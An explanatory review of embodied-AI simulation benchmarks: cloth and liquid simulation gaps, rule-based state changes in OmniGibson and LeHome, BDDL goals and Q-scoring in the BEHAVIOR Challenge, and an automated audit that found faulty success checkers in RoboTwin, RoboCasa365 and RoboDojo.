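*Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of simulated and real cloth. Two robot arms held a cloth by its corners and either flung it or lowered it slowly and dragged it across a table, while a depth camera recorded its surface. The researchers tuned four physics engines (MuJoCo, Bullet, Flex and SOFA) to each of three cloths, then measured the average distance from points on the simulated cloth to the nearest point on the real one.

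All four engines did about equally well in the slow movement. In the fling, MuJoCo and SOFA had roughly half the error of the other two. Even so, MuJoCo's tuned simulation of a chequered cloth was further from the real cloth (an error of 0.067) than a real linen cloth was (0.036 to 0.054, depending on the direction of measurement). Blanco-Mulero and colleagues also ran the tuned engines at other frequencies. Some got no better at a higher frequency, and some became unstable at a lower one, so they concluded that each engine must be retuned whenever the time step changes.

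Their simulated cloth started out already attached to the hands, which left out the grip, later found to be the hardest part. RGBench tests simulators on real garments both with the software moving the held points directly and with a simulated gripper holding them. When a robot lifted a garment, Isaac Sim's error averaged 0.040 over seven garments with direct control and 0.134 with the gripper. For folding, the error rose only from 0.033 to 0.043. Most of the lifting error therefore seems to come from contact between fingers and fabric rather than from how the fabric hangs.

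Older platforms did not simulate this contact. SoftGym, a 2020 benchmark, runs on Flex, a PBD engine, and its agents lift cloth with "pickers" that attach to nearby particles. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026) lists SoftGym as a standard for soft objects. Several later platforms attach the cloth to the gripper when the gripper closes near it.

In FabricBench, Hu and colleagues tested whether simulators could do without such help. They took one two-armed movement that a real robot uses to grasp, hold and release a T-shirt, and replayed it 45 times in each simulator with the shirt in slightly different places. In Isaac Sim with PBD cloth, the fingers passed through the fabric, and the robot never held the shirt with both hands. With two solvers in Newton, the robot held the shirt in 39 and 45 of the replays but never released it, because the fingers stayed embedded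 in the cloth after they opened. With the team's own version, the robot grasped, held and released the shirt every time.

The team had a stake in this result, though the real robot's success shows that the movement itself was sound. *Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2026) also reported poor results in Isaac Sim and Newton, after testing one planning algorithm on the same cloth task in several simulators. The algorithm succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts in FLASH, another new simulator, and in fewer than 60% in Isaac Sim or Newton. But FLASH attaches cloth to the closing gripper, according to Hu and colleagues, which may partly explain its higher success rate.

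Assisted grasping made tasks with rigid objects easier, but it can make tasks with cloth harder. Diffusion Policy, a method that learns movements from demonstrations, lifted a silk cloth in 19 of 50 FabricBench episodes when grasping relied on physical contact, but in only 9 of 50 when the simulator attached and detached the cloth by rule. Small fluctuations in the gripper command kept triggering the release. This result covers only one policy on one task.

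Better contact has not made simulated success rates match real ones. Hu and colleagues trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on simulated demonstrations only and ran it on a real robot. It did worse on the real robot in all six tasks:

| Task | Simulated success (%) | Real success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift silk | 98 | 70 |
| Pack a snack into a bag | 92 | 85 |
| Flatten silk | 86 | 65 |
| Flatten a T-shirt | 82 | 55 |
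| Carry a bag | 66 | 50 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 36 | 35 |

The tasks ranked in nearly the same order of difficulty in both settings, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But with 20 real trials per task, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.99.

These measurements do not apply to liquids. GAUGE leaves out fluids, which Wang and colleagues name as a future extension. A simulator could model a draped shirt well and still model pouring badly, because the shape of a stream depends on effects that cloth tests don't measure, such as how water clings to the lip of a jug.

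### What counts as a successful pour or fold

A program can check that a cup is on a shelf from the positions of the two objects and whether they touch, but there is no such obvious test for a pour. Suppose a robot pours from a jug of water simulated as 800 particles, and at the end 640 are in the cup, 100 are still in the jug and 60 are on the table. The robot has delivered 80% of the water and spilled 7.5%. Another robot that delivered 80% but spilled the other 20% would get the same score if only delivery counted. The task designer has to decide how much spilling is acceptable and how long to let the water settle before counting.

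OmniGibson, the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K, counts a container as filled when liquid takes up more than half of its volume. Spilled liquid does not affect this test, although an activity can separately require a clean floor. A cloth counts as soaked once it has absorbed more than 50 particles, unless a developer sets another value for that kind of object. With particles 5 mm apart, that would be about 6 ml, just over a teaspoon, which might soak a small cloth but not a bath towel.

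A common measure for cloth is the area it covers. FabricBench's test for flattening silk draws a disc with a radius of 5 mm around each cloth particle, seen from above, and divides the total area of the discs by the area for a perfectly flat cloth. Success requires at least 95% coverage and no point higher than 5 cm. For a T-shirt, the minimum coverage is 60%, but the shirt must also match the outline of a flat one closely enough.

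The choice of threshold matters because the cloth in the standard silk task starts with just one corner folded inwards. Based on the geometry of that fold, it already covers roughly 90% of its full area, so a robot that did nothing would pass a threshold of 85%. The partial score has the same weakness because it is the percentage covered at the end. Diffusion Policy averaged 57.3, well below the score of about 90 that a robot would get for leaving the cloth alone.

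Platforms judge folding by key points, which are marked places on the garment such as the sleeves and hem. BEHAVIOR-1K counts a cloth as folded when its key points are close enough together, so a crumpled bundle could also pass. FabricBench sets more conditions for T-shirts. Each side's sleeve and hem points must end up within 35% of their original distance from the shirt's centre line, and the hem must pass the middle of the torso. The folded shirt may be at most 60% of its original width and 65% of its original length, with an average height below 9 cm. These rules exclude many bad folds, but a badly wrinkled shirt can still pass because none of them requires smooth layers.

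A test that looks reasonable can also miss errors in the physics. In FabricBench's packing task, the robot puts a snack bar into a bag and lifts the bag. Hu and colleagues switched off the forces that the cloth exerts on rigid objects and repeated the task 20 times. In every run, the bag rose while the bar stayed on the table. A simpler test would have passed 18 of these runs, but FabricBench's test rejected them because it requires the bar to rise at least half as far as the bag.

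### What OmniGibson changes by rule

Li and colleagues built OmniGibson on NVIDIA's Omniverse platform and PhysX 5. The physics engine computes objects' positions, joint angles and contacts, as well as the movement of liquid and cloth particles. OmniGibson tracks all other changes by storing extra properties for the objects that need them, such as temperature for an apple but not for a table, and updating these at every step. The rules below are the defaults in the 2024 version.

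| Change | Rule | What an agent cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | The food's highest temperature so far lies between its "cooked" and "burnt" limits | Heating food evenly, judging whether the middle is done |
| Slicing | A cutting tool touches the food with a force above 10 N | Sawing, steadying the food, cutting even slices |
| Freezing | The object's temperature is below 0 °C | Telling a frozen surface from a frozen core |
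| Blending | The ingredients all touch one another | Stirring until the mixture is smooth |
| Baking a pie | Dough in an oven reaches a set temperature and turns into a pie | Rolling, filling and shaping the dough |

An object warms up when it is near or inside a heat source that is switched on. It has one temperature throughout, so a steak cannot be burnt outside and raw inside. It counts as cooked once it reaches a set temperature, however briefly, so cooking takes no longer than warming up. Food becomes permanently sliced once a knife presses on it with a force of 10 N, about the weight of a one-litre bottle of water.

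Such rules are adequate for testing a planner. An agent will fail, as it should, if it puts the dough in the oven without turning the oven on, or burns the food by leaving it on the heat too long. The rules are much less adequate for testing manual skill. Stanford's *Announcing the 1st BEHAVIOR Challenge @ NeurIPS 2025* lists cutting and cooking, alongside pouring and wiping, among the low-level manipulation skills that a policy must have. A robot has to bring the knife to the tomato, which tests reaching and holding, but the simulator then cuts the tomato by rule, so the robot's skill at cutting isn't tested.

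### RFUniverse and LeHome

Other platforms differ in which effects they simulate with physics and which with rules. *RFUniverse* (2022) describes a simulator built on the Unity game engine that models the physics of air, water and heat and how they affect one another. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li and colleagues write that RFUniverse and SoftGym come closest to OmniGibson in what they can simulate but have far fewer kinds of task.

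*LeHome* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) presents a household simulator that uses different methods for different materials. It simulates liquids, garments and dust with position-based dynamics, and sausages and burger patties with the finite element method. It simulates flames on a three-dimensional grid and treats coffee beans as small rigid objects. Cutting still follows a rule. When the knife collides with the sausage, the program splits the sausage's mesh along the plane of the blade and creates two new objects. Unlike OmniGibson's yes-or-no state, this lets the robot choose where to cut, but the sausage doesn't resist the knife.

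The LeHome team trained four policies on 50 human demonstrations per task and tested each in 100 episodes. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn from images alone, while SmolVLA and π0 are vision-language-action models. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Task | ACT | Diffusion Policy | SmolVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a garment | 45 | 30 | 70 | 44 |
| Fling a garment flat | 25 | 20 | 36 | 14 |
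| Assemble a burger | 78 | 35 | 40 | 39 |
| Cut a sausage | 77 | 93 | 90 | 75 |
| Pour coffee | 80 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Wipe a surface | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Cutting was the easiest task for three of the four policies, probably in part because a collision is enough to make the cut. Pouring counts as a success if the coffee ends up in the bowl "without spilling", but the paper doesn't specify how many stray particles count as a spill. ACT's 80% success rate on pouring is therefore hard to compare with pouring scores from other platforms.

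LeHome's folding results are puzzling because it uses the Isaac Sim cloth, which the fingers passed through in all but a few of Hu and colleagues' FabricBench replays. Hu and colleagues suggest that platforms that use this cloth rely on task-specific grasping strategies. If so, a policy that folds 70% of garments in LeHome has learned a grip that works on its simulated fabric, and might need a different one for a real shirt.

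LeHome's simulated data helped on real robots. The researchers trained ACT and SmolVLA on 10 real demonstrations per task, with and without added simulated ones. Adding the simulated demonstrations raised average success on folding, burger assembly and wiping from about 15% to about 50%. Each model had 10 trials per task in each condition, and success rose in all six comparisons. The largest gain was in wiping up water, where ACT went from 1 success in 10 to 7. The real trials did not include pouring or cutting.

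This result gives some support to the argument in *RFUniverse* that agents may not need precise physics. People handle things by watching and reacting rather than calculating exact forces, and a robot could do the same. Simulation errors might even help by adding variety to the training data, as developers do deliberately when they vary colours and lighting.

This argument is about training, and it applies poorly to testing. Random variation can make a policy more robust, but many errors in cloth simulation are systematic. In two of the solvers Hu and colleagues tried, the robot never let go of a T-shirt it had picked up. A policy might still learn something useful about folding from such a simulator, but a test in it could not show whether the policy can put a shirt down.

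## How a task is written down and scored

Someone has to define what counts as having "put the fruit away", even in a simulator with perfect physics. One option is to write a separate test for each task, as the FabricBench team did for folding T-shirts. BEHAVIOR-1K instead uses a general language for describing tasks and a single formula for scoring them. Both come from *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), which introduced an earlier benchmark of 100 activities. Competitions in 2025 and 2026 used both to rank robot policies.

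### A task in BDDL

The BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL) describes a task in three parts: the objects, the starting conditions and the goal conditions. The conditions consist of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about one object, such as open(fridge), or a pair of objects, such as inside(apple, fridge). Other predicates cover properties such as temperature, wetness and cleanliness. The simulator computes whether each predicate is true from its physical data and stored properties.

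Here is a small invented task in plain logic, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

Objects: apple 1, apple 2, bowl, fridge, table

Start: on(apple 1, table) ∧ on(apple 2, table) ∧ on(bowl, table) ∧ ¬open(fridge)

Goal: [(inside(apple 1, fridge) ∧ inside(apple 2, fridge)) ∨ (inside(apple 1, bowl) ∧ inside(apple 2, bowl))] ∧ ¬open(fridge)

Srivastava and colleagues treat an activity as a set of possible starting states and a set of acceptable final states. The agent has to get from whichever starting state it receives to any of the acceptable final ones. In one example, two apples must both end up in the fridge or both in a bowl, and the fridge must be closed. The definition doesn't specify a method, so the robot can carry the apples together or one at a time, and put them anywhere in the fridge. Srivastava and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks that tie a goal to one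 scene or one exact position.

The simulator uses each predicate both to set up an episode and to score it. Before an episode, a program called a sampler chooses specific objects and places them so that the starting conditions are true. At the end, the simulator tests whether, for example, inside(apple 1, fridge) is true. The definition names only kinds of object, so the same few lines can put a red apple on a kitchen table in one house and a green one on a dining table in another. In principle, one definition yields an unlimited number of starting states. BEHAVIOR had 15 houses and 1,217 object models to draw on in 2021, and BEHAVIOR-1K has 50 scenes and more than 9,000 models.

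The competitions use only part of this variety. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) varied the positions of task-relevant objects and the robot's starting position, but kept the same objects and background furniture.

People disagree about what a chore involves, so Srivastava and colleagues collected two definitions for each of their 100 activities. For BEHAVIOR-1K, Li and colleagues had members of the public write the definitions, which they could do because BDDL describes objects and their states rather than coordinates. Five experienced annotators checked a sample of the project's annotations and approved more than 96.8% of each type. The definitions are therefore probably sensible, but a score for "tidying bathroom" still measures performance against one written version of a tidy bathroom.

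### The Q-score

To score an episode, the program treats the goal as a set of alternative lists, each of which would complete the task. The fruit task has two:

- **Fridge list:** apple 1 in the fridge, apple 2 in the fridge, fridge closed
- **Bowl list:** apple 1 in the bowl, apple 2 in the bowl, fridge closed

If list i has nᵢ conditions and sᵢ of them are true at the end of the episode, then

Q = max (sᵢ / nᵢ)

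where the maximum runs over all the lists. A robot that completes the task scores 1. These are the scores for some other ways the episode could end:

| Final state | Fridge list | Bowl list | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples on the table, fridge closed (as at the start) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Apples on the table, fridge open | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0 |
| One apple in the fridge, one on the table, fridge open | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0.33 |
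| One apple in the fridge, one on the table, fridge closed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| One apple in the fridge, one in the bowl, fridge closed | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* describes the same calculation as the fraction of completed sub-goals in the best-matched list. The competition's rules give a simpler ratio, the number of satisfied goal predicates divided by the total number. The two agree if the goal has only one list. But the goal in the fruit task contains five predicates, and a robot that put both apples in the bowl would complete the task while satisfying only three of them. The simpler ratio would give it 0.6, so the organisers presumably mean to count only the predicates in the best-matched list.

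By this formula, a robot that does nothing scores 0.33 on the fruit task because the fridge is already closed. A robot that opens the fridge and then gets stuck scores lower. FabricBench's partial score for flattening silk has the same weakness.

The 2025 and 2026 versions of the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* both count the predicates that are true at the end of an episode, with no written correction for those that were already true at the start. But the 2025 results suggest that idle robots earned little or no credit. Three teams completed between 0.8% and 1.4% of episodes, and their Q-scores equalled their success rates to four decimal places, so their failed episodes earned nothing. Four other teams scored exactly zero. If an idle robot earned a quarter of the credit on just one of the 50 tasks, its average would be 0.005, enough to show in these scores. Perhaps very few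 of the goals included a condition that was true at the start, or the scoring program discounted such conditions. These teams may also have attempted only a few tasks. Credit for conditions already met probably did not inflate the 2025 scores by much.

### The 2025 Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) set 50 household tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations of each, for a total of 10,000 demonstrations lasting more than 1,200 hours. People recorded them by teleoperating the simulated robot, which had a wheeled base, two arms and simple grippers. Each episode could last up to twice the average length of the human demonstrations. Eighteen teams entered and tested their own policies on 10 public starting states per task. The organisers then ran the top five on 10 hidden ones.

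| Team | Public success (%) | Hidden success (%) | Public Q | Hidden Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 11.2 | 12.4 | 0.2605 | 0.2599 |
| Comet (NVIDIA Research) | 14.4 | 11.4 | 0.1830 | 0.2514 |
| SimpleAI Robot | 14.0 | 10.8 | 0.1943 | 0.1591 |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 12.8 | 7.6 | 0.1702 | 0.1204 |
| Embodied Intelligence | 6.2 | 5.2 | 0.1110 | 0.0947 |

The winning robot had a Q-score of 0.26 but completed only 62 of 500 hidden episodes, or about one in eight. The runner-up completed 57. The choice of measure could also have changed the ranking. The eventual winner had only the fourth-highest success rate on the public starting states, though both measures put the five teams in the same order on the hidden ones. Embodied Intelligence competed in a separate track in which policies could get the exact positions of objects from the simulator, but it still came fifth.

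*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning policy. The team built it on π0.5 and combined learned behaviour with what they call challenge-specific correction rules. The best-documented rule came from their analysis of failures.

The Robot Learning Collective labelled the causes of failure in 15 of the 50 tasks, and cautions that such labels are subjective. Tasks that the policy never completed usually contained one very precise step, which human operators also found difficult, or a sequence slightly too demanding for the policy. Longer tasks were harder to finish because they had more steps, but length was not a basic obstacle, since the policy could still complete parts of them.

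In one common failure, the robot missed a grasp, closed its gripper on nothing and did not try again, because the demonstrations included only successful attempts and never showed an empty gripper reopening. Training on all 50 tasks helped somewhat, since the policy could use skills from one task to recover in another, such as picking up something it had dropped. This was not enough, so the team added a rule that opens the gripper automatically when it has closed completely. The robot then recovered much as if it had seen such recoveries in training.

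The rule depends on some knowledge of the task, because a robot may also close its gripper to press a button. For their 2026 entry, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues divided the tasks into stages so that a grasp and a press never fall in the same stage (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). The rule can then distinguish a missed grasp from a press. Real robots can sense how far their grippers have closed, so such a rule could work outside the simulator. But the engineers worked out what a closed gripper meant at each stage, so the score does not show that the policy could have done so itself.

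The winning policy also received each task as a learned code instead of an instruction in words, and the team divided the 50 tasks among four trained versions of the policy. Its score therefore provides no evidence that the robot could understand a request to tidy the bathroom.

### The 2026 Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the competition to 100 tasks and 20,000 demonstrations, and raised the number of scenes from three to seven. It kept the 50 tasks from 2025 but cut the time limit to 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. Entries closed on 16 October, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 4 November.

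A Huawei team called The North Star, fourth in 2025, came first. NetEase's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026) also reported Huawei's victory. The hidden-test results for the top six teams, as He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, give them from the official leaderboard, were:

| Team | Q-score | Complete success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2 |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2 |
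| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6 |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0 |
| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9 |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9 |

He and colleagues entered as IF1001 with a world action model, a policy that predicts future camera images together with the robot's movements. On the 50 tasks from 2025, it averaged a Q-score of 0.588 and completed 38.1% of episodes in the team's own tests, compared with 0.260 and 12.4% for the previous year's winner. The new tasks therefore do not explain the improvement, which came despite a stricter time limit. IF1001 averaged 0.613 on the public starting states, almost the same as its hidden score, so the policy did not depend on the starting states that the team could test on.

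General models also made progress. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks after it had practised on other starting states of the same tasks. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639, against 0.108 for their trained policy. The comparison is not fair, because the team picked tasks on which the policy was weak and Astra often looked promising, but it does show that Astra could do much of what the policy could not. Their submission, which included only some of the Astra episodes, placed ninth with a Q-score of 0.446 and a complete-success rate of 27.3%. In tests reported by He and colleagues, another system built on Astra completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each, but used an average of more than 70 million tokens per task, including preparation.

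Such systems benefit because the simulation pauses while they compute, whereas a real pan would keep heating while a robot decided what to do. The BEHAVIOR Challenge allowed one second of accounted time per simulation step, with 30 steps per simulated second, so an entry could run up to 30 times slower than real time. The limit for the longest task was almost 11 hours. Larchenko and colleagues' Astra episodes typically took 17 times as long as the events they simulated.

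Entrants in 2026 could also change the robot and its controllers. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* let them customise the grasping mode, among other settings. A Q-score alone therefore does not show how the robot held objects, although this made a large difference in Li and colleagues' earlier experiments with assisted grasping.

The organisers prohibited teams from combining their best results from several runs, because the same policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next from the same starting state. He and colleagues calculated what such a selection would have done to their own results. They took the best results from all their past evaluations, which included different versions of the system:

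| Selection | Q-score | Complete success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of three full runs) | 0.613 | 40.9 |
| Best result for each task | 0.738 | 55.2 |
| Best result for each starting state | 0.891 | 79.5 |

Either selection would have put them above the winner's hidden score without improving the policy. He and colleagues present these figures as an optimistic upper bound on what their approach could achieve.

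### What partial credit reveals and hides

Partial credit distinguishes policies that nearly succeed from those that achieve nothing. If a fraction S of episodes succeed and the failed ones earn an average credit f, then

Q = S + (1 − S)·f

so f = (Q − S)/(1 − S). In the 2025 hidden test, Comet completed 57 episodes and SimpleAI completed 54, almost the same number. But Comet's failed episodes earned an average of 0.16 and SimpleAI's only 0.06, so Comet usually got further before it failed. For the winners, f rose from 0.16 in 2025 to 0.39 in 2026. The 2026 winner therefore completed more tasks and also got further in those it didn't complete.

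The same average can hide very different patterns. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports one entrant's results task by task, and the following four tasks all have a Q-score of 0.700 over ten episodes. The last column follows from the formula.

| Task | Complete successes out of 10 | Average credit per failed episode |
|---|---|---|
| Spraying fruit trees | 7 | 0 |
| Boxing food after dinner | 5 | 0.40 |
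| Organizing art supplies | 3 | 0.57 |
| Tidying bathroom | 2 | 0.63 |

The success rate is more informative for someone who wants a tidy bathroom, because a robot that finishes the job twice in ten attempts is not much use. Partial credit also matters to a developer, because it suggests that the bathroom policy completes most of the task and that the developer should look at what goes wrong near the end. The failed attempts at spraying trees, by contrast, satisfied no part of the goal.

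The organisers prefer the Q-score because they consider it smoother and more reliable than the success rate. Three full runs by He and colleagues offer some support. The standard deviation was 0.008 for the Q-score, or 1.3% of its average, and 1.0 percentage point for the success rate, or 2.4% of its average. Three runs of one system are not much evidence, but the difference is plausible because missing a single condition turns a success into a failure, while it removes only part of the Q-score.

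Because the Q-score gives credit for each condition met, it is less sensitive than the success rate to improvements in reliability. Suppose a goal has five conditions and the robot meets each with probability p, independently of the others. The expected Q-score is p, but the chance of complete success is p⁵. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected Q-score rises by an eighth, while the chance of complete success rises from 33% to 59%. He et al. saw something similar as they developed their system. Between their basic policy and the final version, the Q-score rose by about two fifths, from 0.434 to 0.613, while the success rate almost doubled, from 21.3% to 40.9%.

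In practice, a task's conditions are not independent. If each task had five independent conditions, the 2026 winner's Q-score of 0.683 would imply a success rate of about 15%, far below the actual 48.2%. One reason for the gap is that a policy may do very well on some tasks and fail completely on others. Larchenko and colleagues' trained policy, for instance, scored at least 0.75 on 13 of the 100 tasks and zero on eight. A Q-score cannot be converted into a success rate, so readers need both.

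The formula also gives every condition the same weight. Suppose a goal requires nine plates to be in a dishwasher and the dishwasher to be on. A robot that loads all the plates but never starts the machine scores 0.9, although the plates are still dirty. The score also depends on how the task writer divides the goal into conditions. If the only condition had been "the plates are clean", the robot would have scored zero.

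There is no partial credit within a single condition, so a part that is almost attached earns nothing. Larchenko and colleagues had Astra take over from their policy for short periods on two tasks, attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors. All eight test episodes scored zero, but the scores could not have shown whether the robot was getting closer to success.

Other benchmarks score parts of a task separately. HumanCLAW, which Meta released in July 2026, has separate scores for finding, reaching and sitting. A yes-or-no test of sitting down would fail both an agent that never finds the chair and one that walks up to it but misses the seat, though the two need different fixes. Behavior-Skill, a test that He and colleagues describe for BEHAVIOR's own tasks, starts the robot partway through an activity and covers 34 kinds of skill. This lets researchers test a late step, such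 as closing a cupboard, even if the robot would rarely get that far by itself. Skills that work separately may still fail in sequence, because a robot can finish one step in a position that prevents it from starting the next.

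## When the automatic success check is wrong

Both the success rate and the Q-score depend on code that reads the simulator's state, and this code can be wrong. In the "shake bottle" task of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, the success checker passes a robot that lifts the bottle 3 cm and never shakes it. This is a phantom success, an episode counted as a success although the robot did not follow the instruction. In "pick dual bottles", the robot has to pick up one bottle with each arm, but the checker also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table. If the robot lifts them anywhere else, the result is a silent failure, an episode counted as a failure although the robot followed the instruction.

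Developers can test a checker by seeing whether an expert demonstration passes, as RoboTwin does with its scripted robot. But this only shows that the checker accepts one correct way to do the task. The expert always shakes the bottle and always brings both bottles to the centre, so neither error appears. A learned policy may stop halfway or find another method, and the demonstration doesn't test those cases. A wrong success is also final, because the benchmark ends the episode as soon as the checker reports success.

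### Three benchmarks and an automated audit

Song and colleagues looked for such errors in three benchmarks.

- **RoboTwin 2.0:** Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTwin 2.0*, describe 50 tasks for two-armed robots, with a library of 731 objects. A language model writes the programs for the scripted experts and revises them after test runs in the simulator.
- **RoboCasa365:** Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, present 365 kitchen tasks in 2,500 virtual kitchens, which combine 50 floor plans from real American homes with 50 styles. The best policy in their multi-task test succeeded in 43% of attempts at single skills, but in under 10% at tasks that combine several.
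- **RoboDojo:** Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, set 42 simulated tasks that test generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and open-ended instructions, alongside 18 tasks on real robots. They evaluated 30 policies and publish the results on a leaderboard.

The audit tool, SimAudit, has four stages, called read, guess, stage and review. First, a language model uses the instruction to list what must be true for the task to be done. It then uses the code to list what the checker accepts. Song and colleagues keep the two lists separate so that the code does not influence how the model interprets the task. In "place object stand", for example, the robot has to put an object on a stand. The checker tests only whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether both grippers have received a command to open, and does not test the object's height.

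Next, the model predicts up to four situations in which the checker would be wrong, and the checker's verdict in each. One prediction for the stand task was that the robot would pass while still holding the object in the air.

The model then stages each situation with a short program that runs in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible. In this case, the robot gripped a computer mouse, carried it over the stand and received the command to open its gripper. One physics step later, the checker reported success, although the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

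Finally, a vision-language model reviews images of the scene from several cameras. It receives the instruction and the checker's verdict but not its code, and judges whether the verdict is wrong. It also rejects situations that could not arise in an episode, such as a floating object.

SimAudit proposed 568 situations, the maximum of four for each of the 142 tasks. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After review and the removal of duplicates, 61 distinct defects remained: 40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures. They affected 49 tasks, about a third.

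Two people reviewed all 61 defects and confirmed each one. They also checked 50 of the rejected situations and found no real defects. Neither check can reveal defects that the model did not propose, so the true number may be higher. The audit took an average of 18 minutes and $0.78 per task, or about $110 for all 142 tasks, so benchmark developers could afford to run one before a release.

### Five causes

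Song and colleagues assigned each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Phantom successes | Silent failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | 0 | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it |
| Unstated requirement | 0 | 15 | A digit 8 fails because it is half a turn from the required orientation, although it looks the same |
| Proxy signal | 10 | 6 | A mouse counts as placed once the gripper receives the command to open |
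| Loose geometry | 10 | 0 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Transient success | 3 | 0 | A stack of three blocks counts although it is already toppling |

A proxy signal is a quantity the checker reads in place of the one that matters. RoboTwin's checkers treat a gripper as open if its last command was above 0.8 and as closed if the command was below 0.2, regardless of the fingers' real position. This causes both false failures and false successes. In "place empty cup", a policy can set the cup on its coaster and move the arm away but fail because its last gripper command was 0.7.

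Some false successes would have become real a moment later. In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the checker reported success while the gripper still held the object. When Song and colleagues continued these ten episodes and opened the gripper, the object ended up in the right place every time. But the benchmark ends each episode at the first reported success, so a policy that would never have let go gets the same credit.

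The direction of the errors differed between benchmarks. RoboTwin had 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures, RoboCasa365 had 17 and 1, and RoboDojo had 3 and 9. Many RoboCasa365 tasks share functions that test only contact and horizontal distance, so a lenient function affects every task that uses it. For instance, fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in it. RoboDojo's errors came mostly from requirements that the instructions don't mention, often about an object's orientation.

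### What the errors did to published policies

Defects matter less if policies rarely encounter them. To find out how often they do, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same episodes with both versions. The repaired checkers measure the force between the fingers and the object instead of reading the gripper command, test only what the instruction asks for, and require success to last for one second. They accepted 1,233 expert episodes, which suggests the repairs did not make the tasks too strict.

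These are the results for all five RoboTwin policies and for two policies from each of the other benchmarks, in percent:

| Benchmark | Policy | Original score | Repaired score | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 3.3 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.1 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Evo-1 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 5.2 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | X-VLA | 64.9 | 61.6 | 4.7 |
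| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |

Scores fell on RoboTwin, fell or stayed the same on RoboCasa365, and rose on RoboDojo. The largest change was on RoboDojo, where 9.1% of VPP's verdicts changed, giving it ten more successes in 110 episodes. But Song and colleagues re-scored only the 11 RoboDojo tasks with a known defect, in ten layouts each. If the checkers for the other 31 tasks are correct, VPP's score on the full benchmark would rise by only about 2.4 points. The RoboCasa365 results also cover only 13 tasks, while the RoboTwin results cover all 50.

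Most of the changes came from a few tasks. In "click bell", the robot has to press a bell. The simulator can report contact between the gripper and the bell when they are up to 2 cm apart, and the original checker counted this as a press. X-VLA often stopped just above the bell, so its success rate fell from 95% to 20% with the repaired checker. π0.5 lost all its successes on this task. LingBot-VA kept all of its successes, but the published counts imply that it was tested on only about five episodes per task.

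In "move stapler pad", the checker instead rejected attempts that followed the instruction. Evo-1 originally scored zero because it left the stapler a few degrees off a required angle that isn't in the instruction. With the repaired checker, it succeeded in most episodes.

### How much the unchanged rankings excuse

None of the re-scored policies changed rank on any of the three benchmarks. This is unsurprising on RoboTwin, where the repairs lowered every score by 3 to 4 points and second and third place were about 25 points apart. The original scores are therefore enough to identify which of these five policies does best on RoboTwin overall.

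The ranking is less reliable when policies have similar scores. On the re-scored RoboDojo tasks, VPP was six successes behind Rex-M1 before the repair and one behind after it. Overall rankings also don't show large errors in single tasks. A buyer who needed a robot to press buttons might have chosen X-VLA for its 95% on "click bell".

Checker errors also matter more as policies improve. LingBot-VLA 2.0 failed 9.2% of its episodes according to the repaired checkers, and the original checkers had counted about a third of those failures as successes. For π0.5, the share was only about 8%, because it failed far more often in ways that the original checkers caught. A developer relying on the original checkers would miss many of a strong policy's few remaining failures.

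In their study of faster policies, Chen and colleagues found that fixing the checkers could reverse rankings, since the original policy and its faster versions were often only a few points apart. In RoboTwin's "place shoe" task, the instruction asks the robot to put a shoe on a mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point left. Accepting both directions raised the original policy's success rate from 65% to 74% and that of the fast version of DP-Cache from 68% to 69%, which put the original policy ahead.

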